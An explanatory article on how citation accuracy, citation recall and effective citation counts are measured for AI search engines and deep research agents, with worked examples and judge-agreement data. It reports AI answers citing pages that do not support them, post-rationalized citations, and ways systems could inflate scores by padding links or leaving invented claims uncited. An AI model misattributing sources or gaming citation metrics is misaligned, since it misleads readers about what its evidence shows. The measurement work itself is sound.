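# Citation accuracy and effective citation counts as measures of AI search and retrieval-augmented answers

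## AI answers with citations and the three ways of scoring them

Citation accuracy and effective citation counts are scores for AI systems that answer questions with links to web pages. Citation accuracy is the share of those links whose pages support the statements beside them. The effective citation count is the average number of supporting links that a system provides per task. Researchers use both to compare AI search engines and newer agents that write long research reports. To compute either score, a person or a program opens the linked pages and looks for evidence that supports the statements.

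Google places an AI answer, the AI Overview, above its ordinary search results. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put its monthly audience at 2.5 billion people. They sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026, and 96% of the questions brought up an Overview. The Overviews averaged 283 words, and those with sources linked to eight or nine pages.

### How an answer gets its links

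Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a language model writes its answer from documents that a search fetches for the question. In a small laboratory version, described in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) cut Wikipedia articles and other web text into passages of roughly 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). For each question, a keyword search picked the five best-matching passages, which were numbered and given to the model. They prompted the model to use only those passages, to end every sentence with exactly one passage number, and to reply "I don't know" if the passages were insufficient. The passage number is the citation, which becomes a link in a commercial product.

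Commercial products often search more widely before they write. Google's AI Mode, a separate tab in its search engine, breaks one question into many related searches and returns a single written response with links (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining AI Mode*). A deep research agent searches in many rounds, using what it has found to choose where to look next, and then writes a long report. The AI developer Anthropic describes its own agent in *How we built our multi-agent research system*. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, each a language model with its own search task. The subagents search in parallel and send back their findings. The lead agent then either orders more searches or combines the findings in a report. Once the report is written, a separate "CitationAgent" goes through it and the documents to work out where the links belong.

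The timing matters because a link added after a sentence is written cannot have shaped it. Some systems write from the model's memory and search for sources afterwards. Others fetch documents, write, and then run a second search for pages to cite. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, argue that neither method can show where a sentence came from. A model that writes text and citations together might show this, but nothing guarantees it. Anthropic's system seems to fall in between, since its CitationAgent adds links late but works from documents that the subagents gathered for the report.

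Longer chains of agents also create more opportunities for citation errors. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) sampled sentences that agents wrote inside three open-source deep research systems and compared each with the material its agent had received. An agent could err by inventing something, relying on material that had reached it without a source, dropping all the citations, or keeping too few. Agents that condensed one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in about 1% to 15% of sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62%. The ranking deserves more confidence than the exact rates because the test covered 20 research tasks and the automated verdicts matched human ones on 76% of 50 sentences.

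### Support, truth and use

A reader can verify a statement from its link only if the linked page contains the evidence. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) call this property verifiability, a term they took from Wikipedia's content policy. In one answer they print, a sentence with two links credits the James Webb Space Telescope with the first direct image of an exoplanet and a picture of the Pillars of Creation. The first link leads to a NASA page reporting that the telescope had confirmed its first exoplanet, which is a different achievement. The second leads to a CNN page that covers only the Pillars. Neither page supports the claim about the exoplanet image, but a reader can't tell that without opening the links. Agnoli and colleagues cite earlier research in which people rarely checked an AI Overview against its sources, so evaluators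 check the links themselves.

Three questions about a citation are easy to confuse: whether the source supports the statement, whether the statement is true, and whether the system used the source when it wrote the statement.

Evaluators usually judge support by a standard from Google researchers called "attributable to identified sources", or AIS. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) defines a statement *s* as attributable to a source *P* if an ordinary listener would agree to the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". The formal definition also requires the statement to make sense on its own once the listener knows the time of speaking. The system must supply *P*, which may be one passage or several from a larger collection such as the web, and the listener must agree with a level of confidence the evaluator chose in advance.

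Their running example is a chatbot that replies "he was 25 years old". An evaluator can't judge that sentence alone, so they first use the conversation to establish that it means George Harrison was 25 when his album *Wonderwall Music* came out. The source is a Wikipedia paragraph that gives Harrison's birth date as 25 February 1943 and the album's release as November 1968. The paragraph doesn't state his age, but the standard allows the evaluator to work it out by subtraction. A harder case is the claim that the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy runs for 558 minutes. The running times of three films (178, 179 and 201 minutes) support it only if the listener knows that those three films make up the trilogy. Careful evaluators can differ on how much an ordinary listener knows.

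AIS deliberately does not judge whether statements are true, and Rashkin and colleagues left the quality of the source to other measures, so a false statement copied correctly from an unreliable page passes the test. The journalist Thomas Germain produced such a case when he published a blog post about an invented hot-dog-eating championship in South Dakota, with himself as the winner. A day later Google listed him first among hot-dog-eating technology journalists and mentioned his victory. A New York Times investigation, reprinted by the Miami Herald as *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, reports this case and one of the opposite kind. Asked when the cellist Yo-Yo Ma entered the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google linked to the organisation's website, which lists him, but wrote that there was no record of his induction.

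Much more often, it seems, the answer is right but the links don't fully support it. For the same investigation, the AI company Oumi ran Google searches using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, reports that 91% of 1,609 Overviews from early 2026 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and supported in every claim. Some of that gap comes from Oumi's scoring method. Oumi judged correctness only on the answer to the question but checked support for every claim in the Overview, so one unsupported detail was enough to fail it. The firm also checked claims against only the text fragment each link pointed to, not the whole page.

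Still, on the 158 questions that Oumi could compare before and after Google upgraded its model, correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while answers that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. That is a small sample, but Agnoli and colleagues, with a much larger one, also found no relation between the accuracy of health Overviews and how well their sources supported them. Oumi's chief executive, Manos Koukoumidis, asked, "Even when the answer is true, how can you know it is true?" Google objected that SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. That objection applies more to the 91% figure than to the missing support.

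Estimates of how often support is missing vary widely, even for this product. Oumi found a third of all claims unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues estimated that 43% of statements with a citation were unsupported; one such Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, advice that none of the cited pages contained. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) compared 98,020 claims with the full text of the cited pages and found only 11% unsupported, most of them missing from the cited pages rather than contradicted by them. The three studies used different Google queries, which probably explains part of the spread. They also checked different amounts of each page and used different standards for support.

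It is harder to tell from outside whether the system used the source than to settle the other two questions. Suppose a system answers that Berlin is the capital of Germany and cites a page that contains this fact. The system may have taken the fact from the page, or the model may have learned it in training and then picked a page that agreed, which Wallat and colleagues call post-rationalization. The answer and citation look the same in both cases. A model that picks pages by matching words could just as well cite a page about Berlin's nightlife.

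Khan and Bhuyan tested for this by planting words from a model's answer in an irrelevant passage. In one example, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. They then pasted four words of that answer into the plot summary of a Batman cartoon and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the Ledger article was still among the passages. The citation switched to the altered passage for 9% to 15% of claims on questions based on Wikipedia and 3% on questions based on other web text. Wallat and colleagues found rates as high as 57% in an earlier version of the test with a much larger model, though they counted only answers that repeated the original wording. These figures measure how often planted words draw a citation. How many ordinary citations misreport where a sentence came from remains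 unknown.

Whether the system used a cited page matters little to a reader who opens the link, because that reader can see whether the evidence is there. It matters more to someone who never opens the link and takes it as a sign that the answer came from research. Citation scores don't help that person, because they measure whether the page supports the answer, not whether the answer is true or whether the system used the page.

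### Accuracy, recall and volume

Evaluators usually work with statement-source pairs, each consisting of one statement and one source cited for it. A sentence with three links gives three pairs. After judging each pair, evaluators have three things to report.

- **Accuracy** is the share of citations that support their statements; many papers call it citation precision.
- **Recall** is the share of statements needing a source that their cited sources fully support.
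- **Volume** is the number of supporting citations, however many bad ones stand beside them.

Recall is measured as well because accuracy only covers the citations an answer includes and doesn't count missing ones. In the health study, 9% of the Overviews cited nothing, rising to nearly 18% for questions that Agnoli and colleagues classed as high risk. Such an answer has no bad citations, but it gives readers no sources to check.

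The AIS standard of 2021, meant for chatbots, summaries and descriptions of tables, was used to judge whether a piece of text was supported by its sources. In 2023, Liu and colleagues used such judgments to calculate recall and precision in an audit of four AI search engines. Liu said in Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) that a source for every statement was "the bare minimum" he needed to start trusting such systems. As deep research agents began producing long reports, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) introduced the average number of effective citations per task in *DeepResearch Bench*, a set of 100 research tasks. They intended it to measure how much valuable, supported information an agent gathers. Whether it does so depends on what the extra citations add.

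### Three answers to the same question

In an invented example of this difficulty, a reader asks what is known about a company's planned battery factory and gets one of three answers.

Answer A has five statements. Four of them have one citation each, and the fifth has none. Three of the four citations support their statements, and the other does not.

Answer B has the same text but more links. Each of the three supported statements gains three more pages, all reprinting the same press release from the company. The statement with the bad citation gains two more pages, which do not support it either. The fifth statement still has no citation.

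Answer C keeps the text and links of answer A and adds three new statements about the factory, each citing one good source that is independent of the others.

| Answer | Statements | Citations | Citations that support their statement | Statements with at least one supporting citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 5 | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |

A reader who checks every link in B follows eleven more than in A but can confirm only the same three statements. Checking every link in C takes three more clicks than in A and gives the reader three new facts, though C still has A's bad citation and uncited fifth statement.

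## Matching statements to sources and judging support

Scoring an answer's citations takes five steps. An evaluator splits the answer into statements, decides which text each citation covers, removes duplicates and fetches the cited pages. A person or a judge model (a language model that does the checking) then decides whether each page supports its statement. Evaluators make different choices at every step, and those choices alone can change a score by tens of percentage points.

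Suppose a report on the battery factory contains these sentences, the last from its closing summary. The bracketed words stand for links.

> The factory will stand near Leipzig. It will open in 2028 and employ 1,200 people (press release; newspaper). Farmers nearby oppose it (farmers' union). The state will pay a tenth of the cost (ministry).
>
> Local farmers are against the factory (farmers' union).

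The press release gives the location and the opening year but not the number of jobs. The newspaper article gives the location and the number of jobs but not the year. The union's page confirms the opposition, and the ministry's page fails to load.

In a simple method, the evaluator treats each sentence as one statement and applies each citation only to its own sentence. The evaluator counts repeats, excludes pages that fail to load, and accepts a page only if it supports the whole sentence. That leaves four statement-source pairs. The union's page passes twice, while the press release and the newspaper fail because each supports only half of its sentence, so citation accuracy is 50%. The table shows the effect of changing one choice while keeping the others the same.

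| Choice | Supported pairs | Citation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple method | 2 of 4 | 50% |
| Split sentences into single claims | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Let a citation also cover uncited sentences before it | 4 of 6 | 67% |
| Merge repeated statements with the same source | 1 of 3 | 33% |
| Count pages that fail to load as unsupported | 2 of 5 | 40% |
| Give half credit for partial support | 3 of 4 | 75% |

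### Splitting the answer and assigning the citations

Splitting an answer by sentence takes little effort and is easy to repeat. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* for ALCE, an early automatic benchmark of citation quality. They treated every sentence as needing a source because almost all the sentences in their answers contained something worth checking.

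Other studies use a language model to split answers into statements. In *DeepTRACE*, an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents, Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 break each answer into statements and mark those that contain no information, such as "That's a great question!" In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) instead use an ordinary program that finds links by their formatting and then cuts the text into sentences. The program produces the same list every time, whereas a language model may pick out different statements on a second run.

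Two evaluators can disagree about citation quality because they check different statements. Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested the citation scores of ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer science questions. At first the experts and the judge model each chose which statements to check, and their citation scores agreed in 50% to 63% of comparisons. Once both assessed the same statements, agreement rose to 69% on whether a statement had full support and 75% on individual citations.

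Scores also depend on how much text is checked at once. *ALiiCE* (2024) uses a sentence's grammar to divide it at its citations. A sentence about cups made of glass or plastic, with one source after "glass" and two after "plastic", becomes one claim about each material. On GPT-4 answers with citations in mid-sentence, checking claims instead of sentences lowered recall from 76% to 69% but raised precision from 66% to 76%. Precision rose because ALCE's sentence-level rule can reject a page that correctly supports half of a sentence if another cited page supports all of it.

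Claim splitting also produces some nonsense. One medical sentence yielded the claim that the signs of fetal death include "gas Deuel's halo sign". Such mistakes seem to have little effect on the verdicts about support, which changed for only 37 of 5,858 such claims after GPT-3.5 cleaned them up.

After splitting the text, the evaluator has to decide which sentences each citation covers. Writers often put one reference at the end of a passage and mean it to cover everything above, so Onweller and colleagues apply a citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage. ALCE applies a citation only to the sentence that contains it. The broader rule can raise or lower a system's scores. In the factory example, it adds two supported pairs because both pages mention Leipzig. If neither did, it would add two unsupported pairs and accuracy would fall to 33%.

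Matching statements to sources is even harder in tables, because a reference at the end of a cell may cover one number or a whole row. Hirsch and colleagues left numeric table cells out of their recall figures and their comparison of systems, so those results apply only to prose.

Sentences with many citations are expensive to judge. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) reports on a shared test in which research groups submitted answers to the same questions. TREC is a long-running series of search-engine evaluations, and the US standards institute NIST paid for the human judges. Groups could cite up to 20 passages per sentence, but the organisers could afford to judge only the first. A sentence that cited one good passage followed by 19 useless ones therefore scored the same as a sentence that cited only the good passage, although the paper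 describes its precision score as a penalty for over-citation.

### Duplicates and pages that fail to load

Long reports often repeat facts because a summary restates the findings. In DeepResearch Bench, Du and colleagues use the judge model to find statements that cite the same URL for exactly the same fact, and keep only one. This stops an agent from raising its effective citation count by restating a supported fact. Removing duplicates can also lower citation accuracy if the repeated statement was supported, or raise it if the statement was unsupported.

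The rule compares statements only within one web address, so a press release that appears on four websites still produces four pairs. The TREC organisers avoided some of this duplication by removing near-identical documents from their collection before anyone searched it, which cut the collection from 12.0 million documents to 11.0 million. Evaluators of products that search the live web can't remove duplicates in advance.

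With a fixed collection, evaluators also don't have to fetch pages. ALCE stores its sources as 100-word passages, and the TREC passages are usually 500–1,000 characters long. For live pages, Du et al. and Narayanan Venkit et al. both use Jina Reader, which converts web pages to plain text. In the DeepTRACE audit, it returned an error for about 15% of addresses because the page had disappeared or was behind a paywall. The pages that did load sometimes had menus and advertisements mixed into the text, but a check of roughly 100 of them found only minor problems.

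Narayanan Venkit and colleagues excluded pages that failed to load, noting that users probably couldn't open them either. That seems a better reason to count these pages against the system than to exclude them, since a reader can't check a statement against a page that won't open. Onweller and colleagues instead test separately whether each link works, and they score a link zero if the page is missing, times out or blocks the testing program.

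The treatment of citations that fail to load can change measured accuracy substantially. Suppose 15 of 100 citations fail to load and 68 of the other 85 support their statements. Excluding the failures gives an accuracy of 80%, while counting them as unsupported gives 68%. Excluding them also favours systems with many dead links. In Onweller and colleagues' tests, one of 2,159 link checks failed for GPT-5.4, but 19% failed for Llama 4 Maverick. Counting every failure as unsupported can penalise working links, because some websites block automated visitors but open normally for people. Reporting failures separately, as Onweller and colleagues do, at least lets readers see how much they affect the score.

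ScholarQA-CS2 checks citations against excerpts that the systems supply, so it doesn't need to fetch the sources. A citation that gives only the source's title can earn half credit. Excerpts save the judge from searching the whole source for evidence, but the system under test chooses them and could omit a later paragraph that qualifies or contradicts the excerpt.

### Two levels of support or three

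The judge compares the statement with the source text and decides whether the source supports it. DeepResearch Bench and DeepTRACE use two levels, "support" and "not support". Onweller and colleagues count doubtful cases as unsupported.

Thakur and colleagues graded support on three levels. A passage earns 1 point if it backs everything in the sentence (full support), 0.5 if it backs some of it (partial support), and 0 if it backs none of it (no support). Their instructions suggest the "according to" test from the AIS standard. They gave the judge model one passage at a time because it seemed to do worse with several.

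The choice of scale matters most when the statements are whole sentences. In the factory example, half credit raises accuracy from 50% to 75% because two pages each support half of one sentence. If the evaluator first splits that sentence into single claims, no partial cases remain and the two scales give the same result. ScholarQA-CS2 counts a partly supporting citation towards precision, but counts a claim towards recall only if its sources support it fully.

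The scale also affects how reliable a judge appears. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) compares a judge model with a legal expert on citations in Chinese research reports. It measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. Kappa was 0.82 for the judge's labels but 0.87 for the scores derived from them, because some labels, such as "minor omission" and "consistent", earned the same score and confusing them no longer counted as a disagreement.

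### How well judges agree with people

Du and colleagues chose Gemini-2.5-Flash as the judge for DeepResearch Bench after testing it on 100 random statement-source pairs. Its judgments matched human labels on 96% of the pairs labeled "support" and 92% of those labeled "not support". A larger, more expensive model did about as well.

The same model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, did much worse in the ScholarQA-CS2 check, where Hwang and colleagues found agreement of 69% and 75% on 80 claims. It was usually more lenient than the experts. The task differed in that the judge worked from excerpts, partial support was a possible verdict, and specialists checked the judge. An agreement rate therefore depends on the test as well as the model, so an evaluator who borrows a judge from another benchmark can't assume it will be as reliable.

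The DeepTRACE audit involved around 80,000 support judgments, far too many to check by hand. Two annotators repeated 100 of them, and their verdicts had a correlation of 0.62 with the judge's, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call moderate agreement. As a rough conversion, a correlation of 0.62 would mean agreement on 81% of pairs if half the pairs had support and the judge erred equally often in both directions.

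ALCE's evaluator is the oldest of these. It uses a model called TRUE, trained for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The evaluator agreed with human verdicts 85.1% of the time for recall and 77.6% for precision. Agreement is lower for precision partly because the evaluator misses partial support from a single citation. These figures date from 2023 and are weak evidence of how well current judges perform.

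The largest comparison, from TREC 2024, has 10,907 human judgments on 45 submissions and 36 topics. On 22 of the topics, NIST's judges chose among the three levels without seeing the label from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and they agreed with it in 56% of cases. On the other 14 topics, they saw GPT-4o's label before deciding, and agreement rose to 72%. Some of that rise probably comes from judges accepting a label they would not have chosen themselves.

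GPT-4o also judged support more leniently than people did. People working from scratch found no support in 35% of cases, against 18% for GPT-4o. With half credit for partial support, the pooled human verdicts give a score of 53% and GPT-4o's give 64%. This 11-point gap comes entirely from the choice of judge, but a gap that size between two answer engines would look like a clear win for one of them. The choice of judge had much less effect on the ranking of the submissions, with a rank correlation above 0.79 between the two sets of scores (1 would mean the same order).

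Thakur and colleagues had another person judge 537 of the disagreements afresh, and this person sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge. In the cases from topics judged from scratch, the new verdict matched GPT-4o's 51% of the time, the original human judge's 31% of the time, and neither in the rest. For the other topics, it matched GPT-4o's 52% of the time and the original human judge's 37% of the time.

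When judging support, GPT-4o confused related terms, such as "police" and "security specialists", and sometimes missed an unsupported detail at the end of a sentence. It also tended to rate a passage as partial support when the passage only shared the sentence's theme. Human judges overlooked evidence in the middle of a passage. One found no support for the statement that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Human judges also seem to have relied at times on what they already knew about the topic.

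A second model does little to catch such errors, because it may make the same ones. Given the same disputed cases, Meta's Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more often than with either person, and both models labelled about half of the cases "partial support".

Some judges newer than GPT-4o, a 2024 model, come closer to human judgments. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) tests DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 70 medical claims, each paired with a word-for-word quote from its source. On a three-level scale, the judge agreed with one annotator on 91.4% of the pairs and with the other on 88.6%, while the annotators agreed with each other on 91.4%. In every disagreement, the judge was stricter than the annotator. Both annotators confirmed all 30 pairs it marked as fully supported. However, a short quote is much easier to judge than a whole web page, so these agreement rates are probably an upper limit for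 checking ordinary links.

*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compares several recent models with human annotators as judges of claims from AI search that draws on more than text. The models agreed with one annotator on 80% to 90% of 102 claims, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 88% of the 49 claims they both labelled. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the annotator accepted, apparently because it applied a rule against overstatement more strictly.

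A newer model isn't always necessary. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) reports kappas of 0.79 to 0.88 for GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, on five kinds of citation judgment. Three people labelled each of the 200 samples in every test. Clear categories may have mattered more than how capable the judge model was. On well-defined tasks, a good judge model now agrees with people about as often as people agree with one another, though roughly one verdict in ten is still in dispute.

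### What judge errors do to the scores

Whether that matters depends on which way the errors go and how many bad citations an answer contains. If the DeepResearch Bench figures are taken as the judge's hit rates, it accepts 96% of supported pairs and rejects 92% of unsupported ones. With 200 pairs, of which 150 are truly supported, it would correctly accept 144 and wrongly accept four. The total is 148, so measured accuracy would be 74% instead of 75%.

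Ten of the 200 verdicts are wrong, but most of the errors cancel out. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes the same effect in a check of encyclopedia-style claims written by a language model. The judge had placed 33 sampled claims in each of three classes. Human experts reclassified some of them but ended with totals of 37, 24 and 38.

Now the system adds 100 citations to the same answer, none of which supports anything. The judge accepts about eight of them, so the count of supported pairs rises from 148 to 156 although the reader has gained no evidence. Accuracy falls from 74% to 52%, but an evaluator who reports only the count would see a small improvement.

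The general relation is simple. If *p* is the true share of supported pairs, the judge reports

measured accuracy = 0.96*p* + 0.08(1 − *p*) = 0.08 + 0.88*p*.

The errors cancel when *p* is two thirds. The judge understates accuracy above that point and overstates it below, so a perfect system would score 96% and a system whose citations never supported its statements would score 8%. Differences between systems also shrink, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.8. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct the measured score by subtracting 0.08 and dividing the result by 0.88.

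In practice nobody knows those rates precisely. If a quarter of the 100 test pairs were unsupported, the 92% would rest on 25 pairs, of which the judge got 23 right. With so few pairs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 75% to 98%, so the judge could accept as few as two or as many as 25 of every 100 worthless citations. GPT-4o's record at TREC falls within that range. People judging from scratch found no support in 35% of cases, and GPT-4o gave full support to about one in six of those. Given the results of the re-judging, some of these disagreements must be human errors.

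Error rates can also differ between systems, and the correction above can't fix that unless the evaluator measures them separately for each system. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, reports from the research assistant Elicit were a consistent source of disagreement between the judge and the experts. Excluding them raised agreement from 69% to 75% on full support and from 75% to 81% on individual citations. If a judge is more lenient towards one system's style of report, that system gains an advantage that a larger test won't remove.

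### Asking the same question again

Even with a perfect judge, the score would change if the evaluator ran the test again. Pykälä and Kaski (2026), in *Self-Consistency of Entity Sets and Citations in a Deep Research System*, sent Google's deep research agent the same cybersecurity question ten times. Each report cited between 66 and 101 different web addresses, with a median of 79. For every pair of reports, they divided the number of addresses that both cited by the number that at least one cited. The median was just over 0.01, which means that two reports of typical length had one or two addresses in common.

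The reports were more similar in substance than this suggests. The same measure gave 0.12 for the organisations, products and other named things they mentioned, and the overlap was highest for countries and known hacker groups. Pages at different addresses can also contain the same information. The experiment covered only one question and one product, so its exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

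For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026), Sielinski, of the company IQRush, sent shopping questions on three topics to Perplexity, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Google's Gemini on nine consecutive days. Measured by website instead of exact address, the typical overlap between two answers to the same question was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Website shares also fluctuated when Sielinski repeated the questions on one topic every ten minutes, too short a time for the web to have changed much.

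Search is one source of this variation. *DR Tulu* (2025), which presents a trained research agent, reports that two identical search requests sent at nearly the same time can return noticeably different results, and that requests a week apart differ more. An agent that finds a different page early on will then run different searches. *TaxoBench* (2026) runs every model three times, both with fixed documents and with live search. With fixed documents, one of its main scores varied by less than half a percentage point. Live search produced more variation, although the strongest and weakest systems kept their rankings.

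An agent could cite 79 new pages on each run and support its statements equally well, so different links do not necessarily mean a different score. To find out whether the score changes, evaluators have to repeat the whole test and score each run, which is expensive for long reports.

In the original DeepResearch Bench results, Google's agent had a citation accuracy of 81.4% and OpenAI's had 78.0%, a gap of 3.4 points over 100 tasks. Suppose each system's accuracy varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points. Each average then has a standard error of 2 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.8. A 95% interval around the gap would extend about 5.5 points in each direction, so the order of the two systems could easily be due to chance. If both agents struggled with the same tasks, comparing them task by task would give a narrower interval.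 Running the same 100 tasks several times would average out random variation between runs, but only new tasks can reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions.

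## Citation accuracy and citation recall

Once every statement-source pair has a verdict, evaluators count the verdicts and divide to get a score. They still have to decide whether to count a page that supports only half a sentence or a fourth copy of the same page, and whether a long report should weigh more than a short one.

### The basic formulas

Many evaluators use some version of the two scores from the 2023 audit by Liu and colleagues. Accuracy, which they call precision, is the share of citations that support the statements they are attached to. Recall is the share of statements needing a source that are fully supported. They hold that every statement about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be obvious to another. They leave out only sentences such as questions to the user and remarks a system makes about itself.

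To judge recall, an evaluator reads all the pages cited for a statement together, as if they were one long page. An extra page therefore almost never lowers recall. Liu and colleagues point out that an answer citing every page on the internet for every statement would have high recall, but its precision would be very low because most of the pages would be irrelevant. They combine the two scores into one, called F1:

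F1 = 2 × accuracy × recall ÷ (accuracy + recall)

Citation F1 is the harmonic mean of citation accuracy and citation recall, which stays close to the lower of the two. An accuracy of 100% with a recall of 20% gives an F1 of 0.33, while the ordinary average would be 0.60.

The formulas give these results for the three answers about the battery factory:

| Answer | Accuracy | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
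| A | 3 of 4 (75%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.67 |
| B (A with more links) | 12 of 15 (80%) | 3 of 5 (60%) | 0.69 |
| C (A with three new sourced facts) | 6 of 7 (86%) | 6 of 8 (75%) | 0.80 |

C's higher scores are justified, but B's are not. B has the same text as A and lets the reader confirm the same three statements, yet its accuracy and F1 are both higher. Adding citations raises accuracy whenever a larger share of the new citations than of the existing ones support their statements. Nine of the eleven citations added to B do so, or 82%, compared with 75% of the citations in A.

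Most of B's extra pages are relevant but repeat each other, so this case differs from the example of citing the whole internet, where the extra pages are irrelevant. B's recall stays at 60% because the reprints were all cited for statements that already had a good source.

### Pages that support part of a sentence

In the factory report, the sentence about the opening year and the number of jobs cites a press release that gives only the year and a newspaper that gives only the number of jobs. Together, the two sources support the whole sentence, so it would be odd to call both citations bad.

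Liu and colleagues count a citation if its page supports the whole statement. They also count a page that supports part of the statement, provided that the cited pages together support all of it and no single page does so alone. Both factory citations therefore pass. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which proposes scores for answers based on video as well as text, describes a stricter framework called ARGUE, under which both would fail because each cited document must support the entire sentence.

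Gao and colleagues needed a rule that a program could apply for ALCE. Their judge model couldn't recognise partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it instead. They therefore test what happens when they remove a citation. ALCE counts a citation as irrelevant if both of these are true:

- its page does not support the statement alone;
- the other cited pages still support the statement without it.

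If the cited pages together don't support the statement, all its citations fail. Otherwise, each citation passes unless it is irrelevant. In the factory sentence, both pages pass because removing either one would leave part of the sentence unsupported.

The rule gives the wrong result when a third page corroborates one half of the sentence. Suppose the report also cites a second newspaper that gives the number of jobs. The press release still passes because it is the only source for the year, but each newspaper now fails because the other already supports the jobs figure. Adding this independent source cuts precision from 100% to 33%.

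Gao and colleagues acknowledge this flaw, and it shows up in their comparison with human raters, who accepted about a third of the citations that ALCE marked as irrelevant.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, propose a repair. Their version accepts a page if it supports the statement alone, or if it completes the evidence for some group of the other cited pages that would not be sufficient without it. The first newspaper completes the evidence when paired with the press release, and so does the second, so all three citations pass. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out the condition that the group must be insufficient without the page. Taken literally, it could let a useless page pass by pairing it with a good one.)

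Qian and colleagues scored the same answers under both rules, so any difference comes from the rule alone. On ELI5, a set of "explain like I'm five" questions from Reddit, GPT-3.5 had a precision of 25% under ALCE's rule and 47% under theirs, which moved it from last to third among the seven models they tested with example prompts. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, its precision rose from 52% to 68%, which moved it from fifth to first. Most other models gained only a few points, presumably because they cited fewer overlapping sources. Qian and colleagues say the choice of rule depends on whether concise or comprehensive citation suits the situation, and they report both scores.

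They also loosened ALCE's recall, which expects a source for every sentence. Their version leaves an uncited sentence out of the calculation if none of the documents given to the model supports it. This is meant to excuse common knowledge and phrases such as "Next, I will answer the question", but it also excuses uncited claims that the system invented. The change had little effect in their tests, raising GPT-3.5's recall on ELI5 from 23% to 25%, but a system trained on this score could learn to leave invented claims uncited.

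### Copies of the same page

Answer B is redundant in a different way, because each of its three supported statements has four links to pages that each support it alone. ALCE marks a citation as irrelevant only if its page is insufficient alone, so it marks none of these twelve citations as irrelevant, and B's precision stays at 80%.

Gao and colleagues chose this deliberately. They argue that people often cite more than one source to make a claim more credible, and that readers may appreciate the extra sources for something as important as medical advice. They allowed at most three citations per statement, which limited how many extra sources a system could cite.

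To discourage copies, an evaluator could instead fail every citation that the statement doesn't need, but that rule is too strict. Any one of B's four links can be removed as long as the other three stay, so all of them fail and B's accuracy drops to zero. A less strict version would remove surplus links one at a time until each supported statement had one left, then count those that remain. Three of B's 15 links would count, for an accuracy of 20%.

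Both versions count four reprints of a press release the same as four independent investigations that reached the same conclusion, because they compare each page with the statement but not with the other pages.

The table applies each rule to the sentence about the opening year and the jobs. It adds a company brochure that gives both facts.

| Pages cited for the sentence | Every page must support all of it | Liu and colleagues | ALCE | Qian and colleagues | Fail every removable citation |
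|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press release (year), newspaper (jobs) | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| The same pages and a second newspaper (jobs) | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Brochure (both), press release (year) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Two copies of the brochure | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 |

Splitting the sentence into two claims would remove most of these differences, but the problem of copies would remain.

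### Averaging the verdicts

Evaluators also have to combine results from many answers. Suppose a system answers two questions. Its short answer has two citations, both good, and its long report has 18, of which nine are good. Pooling all 20 citations gives an accuracy of 11 out of 20, or 55%. Averaging the accuracy of the two answers, 100% and 50%, gives 75%.

The system then answers a third question without citing anything. Pooled accuracy stays at 55%, because there are no new citations to count. The average across tasks stays at 75% if the evaluator skips the uncited answer, but falls to 50% if the evaluator scores that answer as zero.

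DeepResearch Bench averages citation accuracy across tasks and gives zero to a report without citations. Averaging this way keeps one report with many links from dominating the result, but a single link in a short report can count as much as a hundred links in a long one. Pooling all links is better for estimating how likely a randomly chosen link is to be accurate, while averaging across tasks is better for estimating the accuracy of a typical report. Giving zero to uncited reports also makes the accuracy score reflect recall slightly, although a report can avoid the penalty with a single accurate citation.

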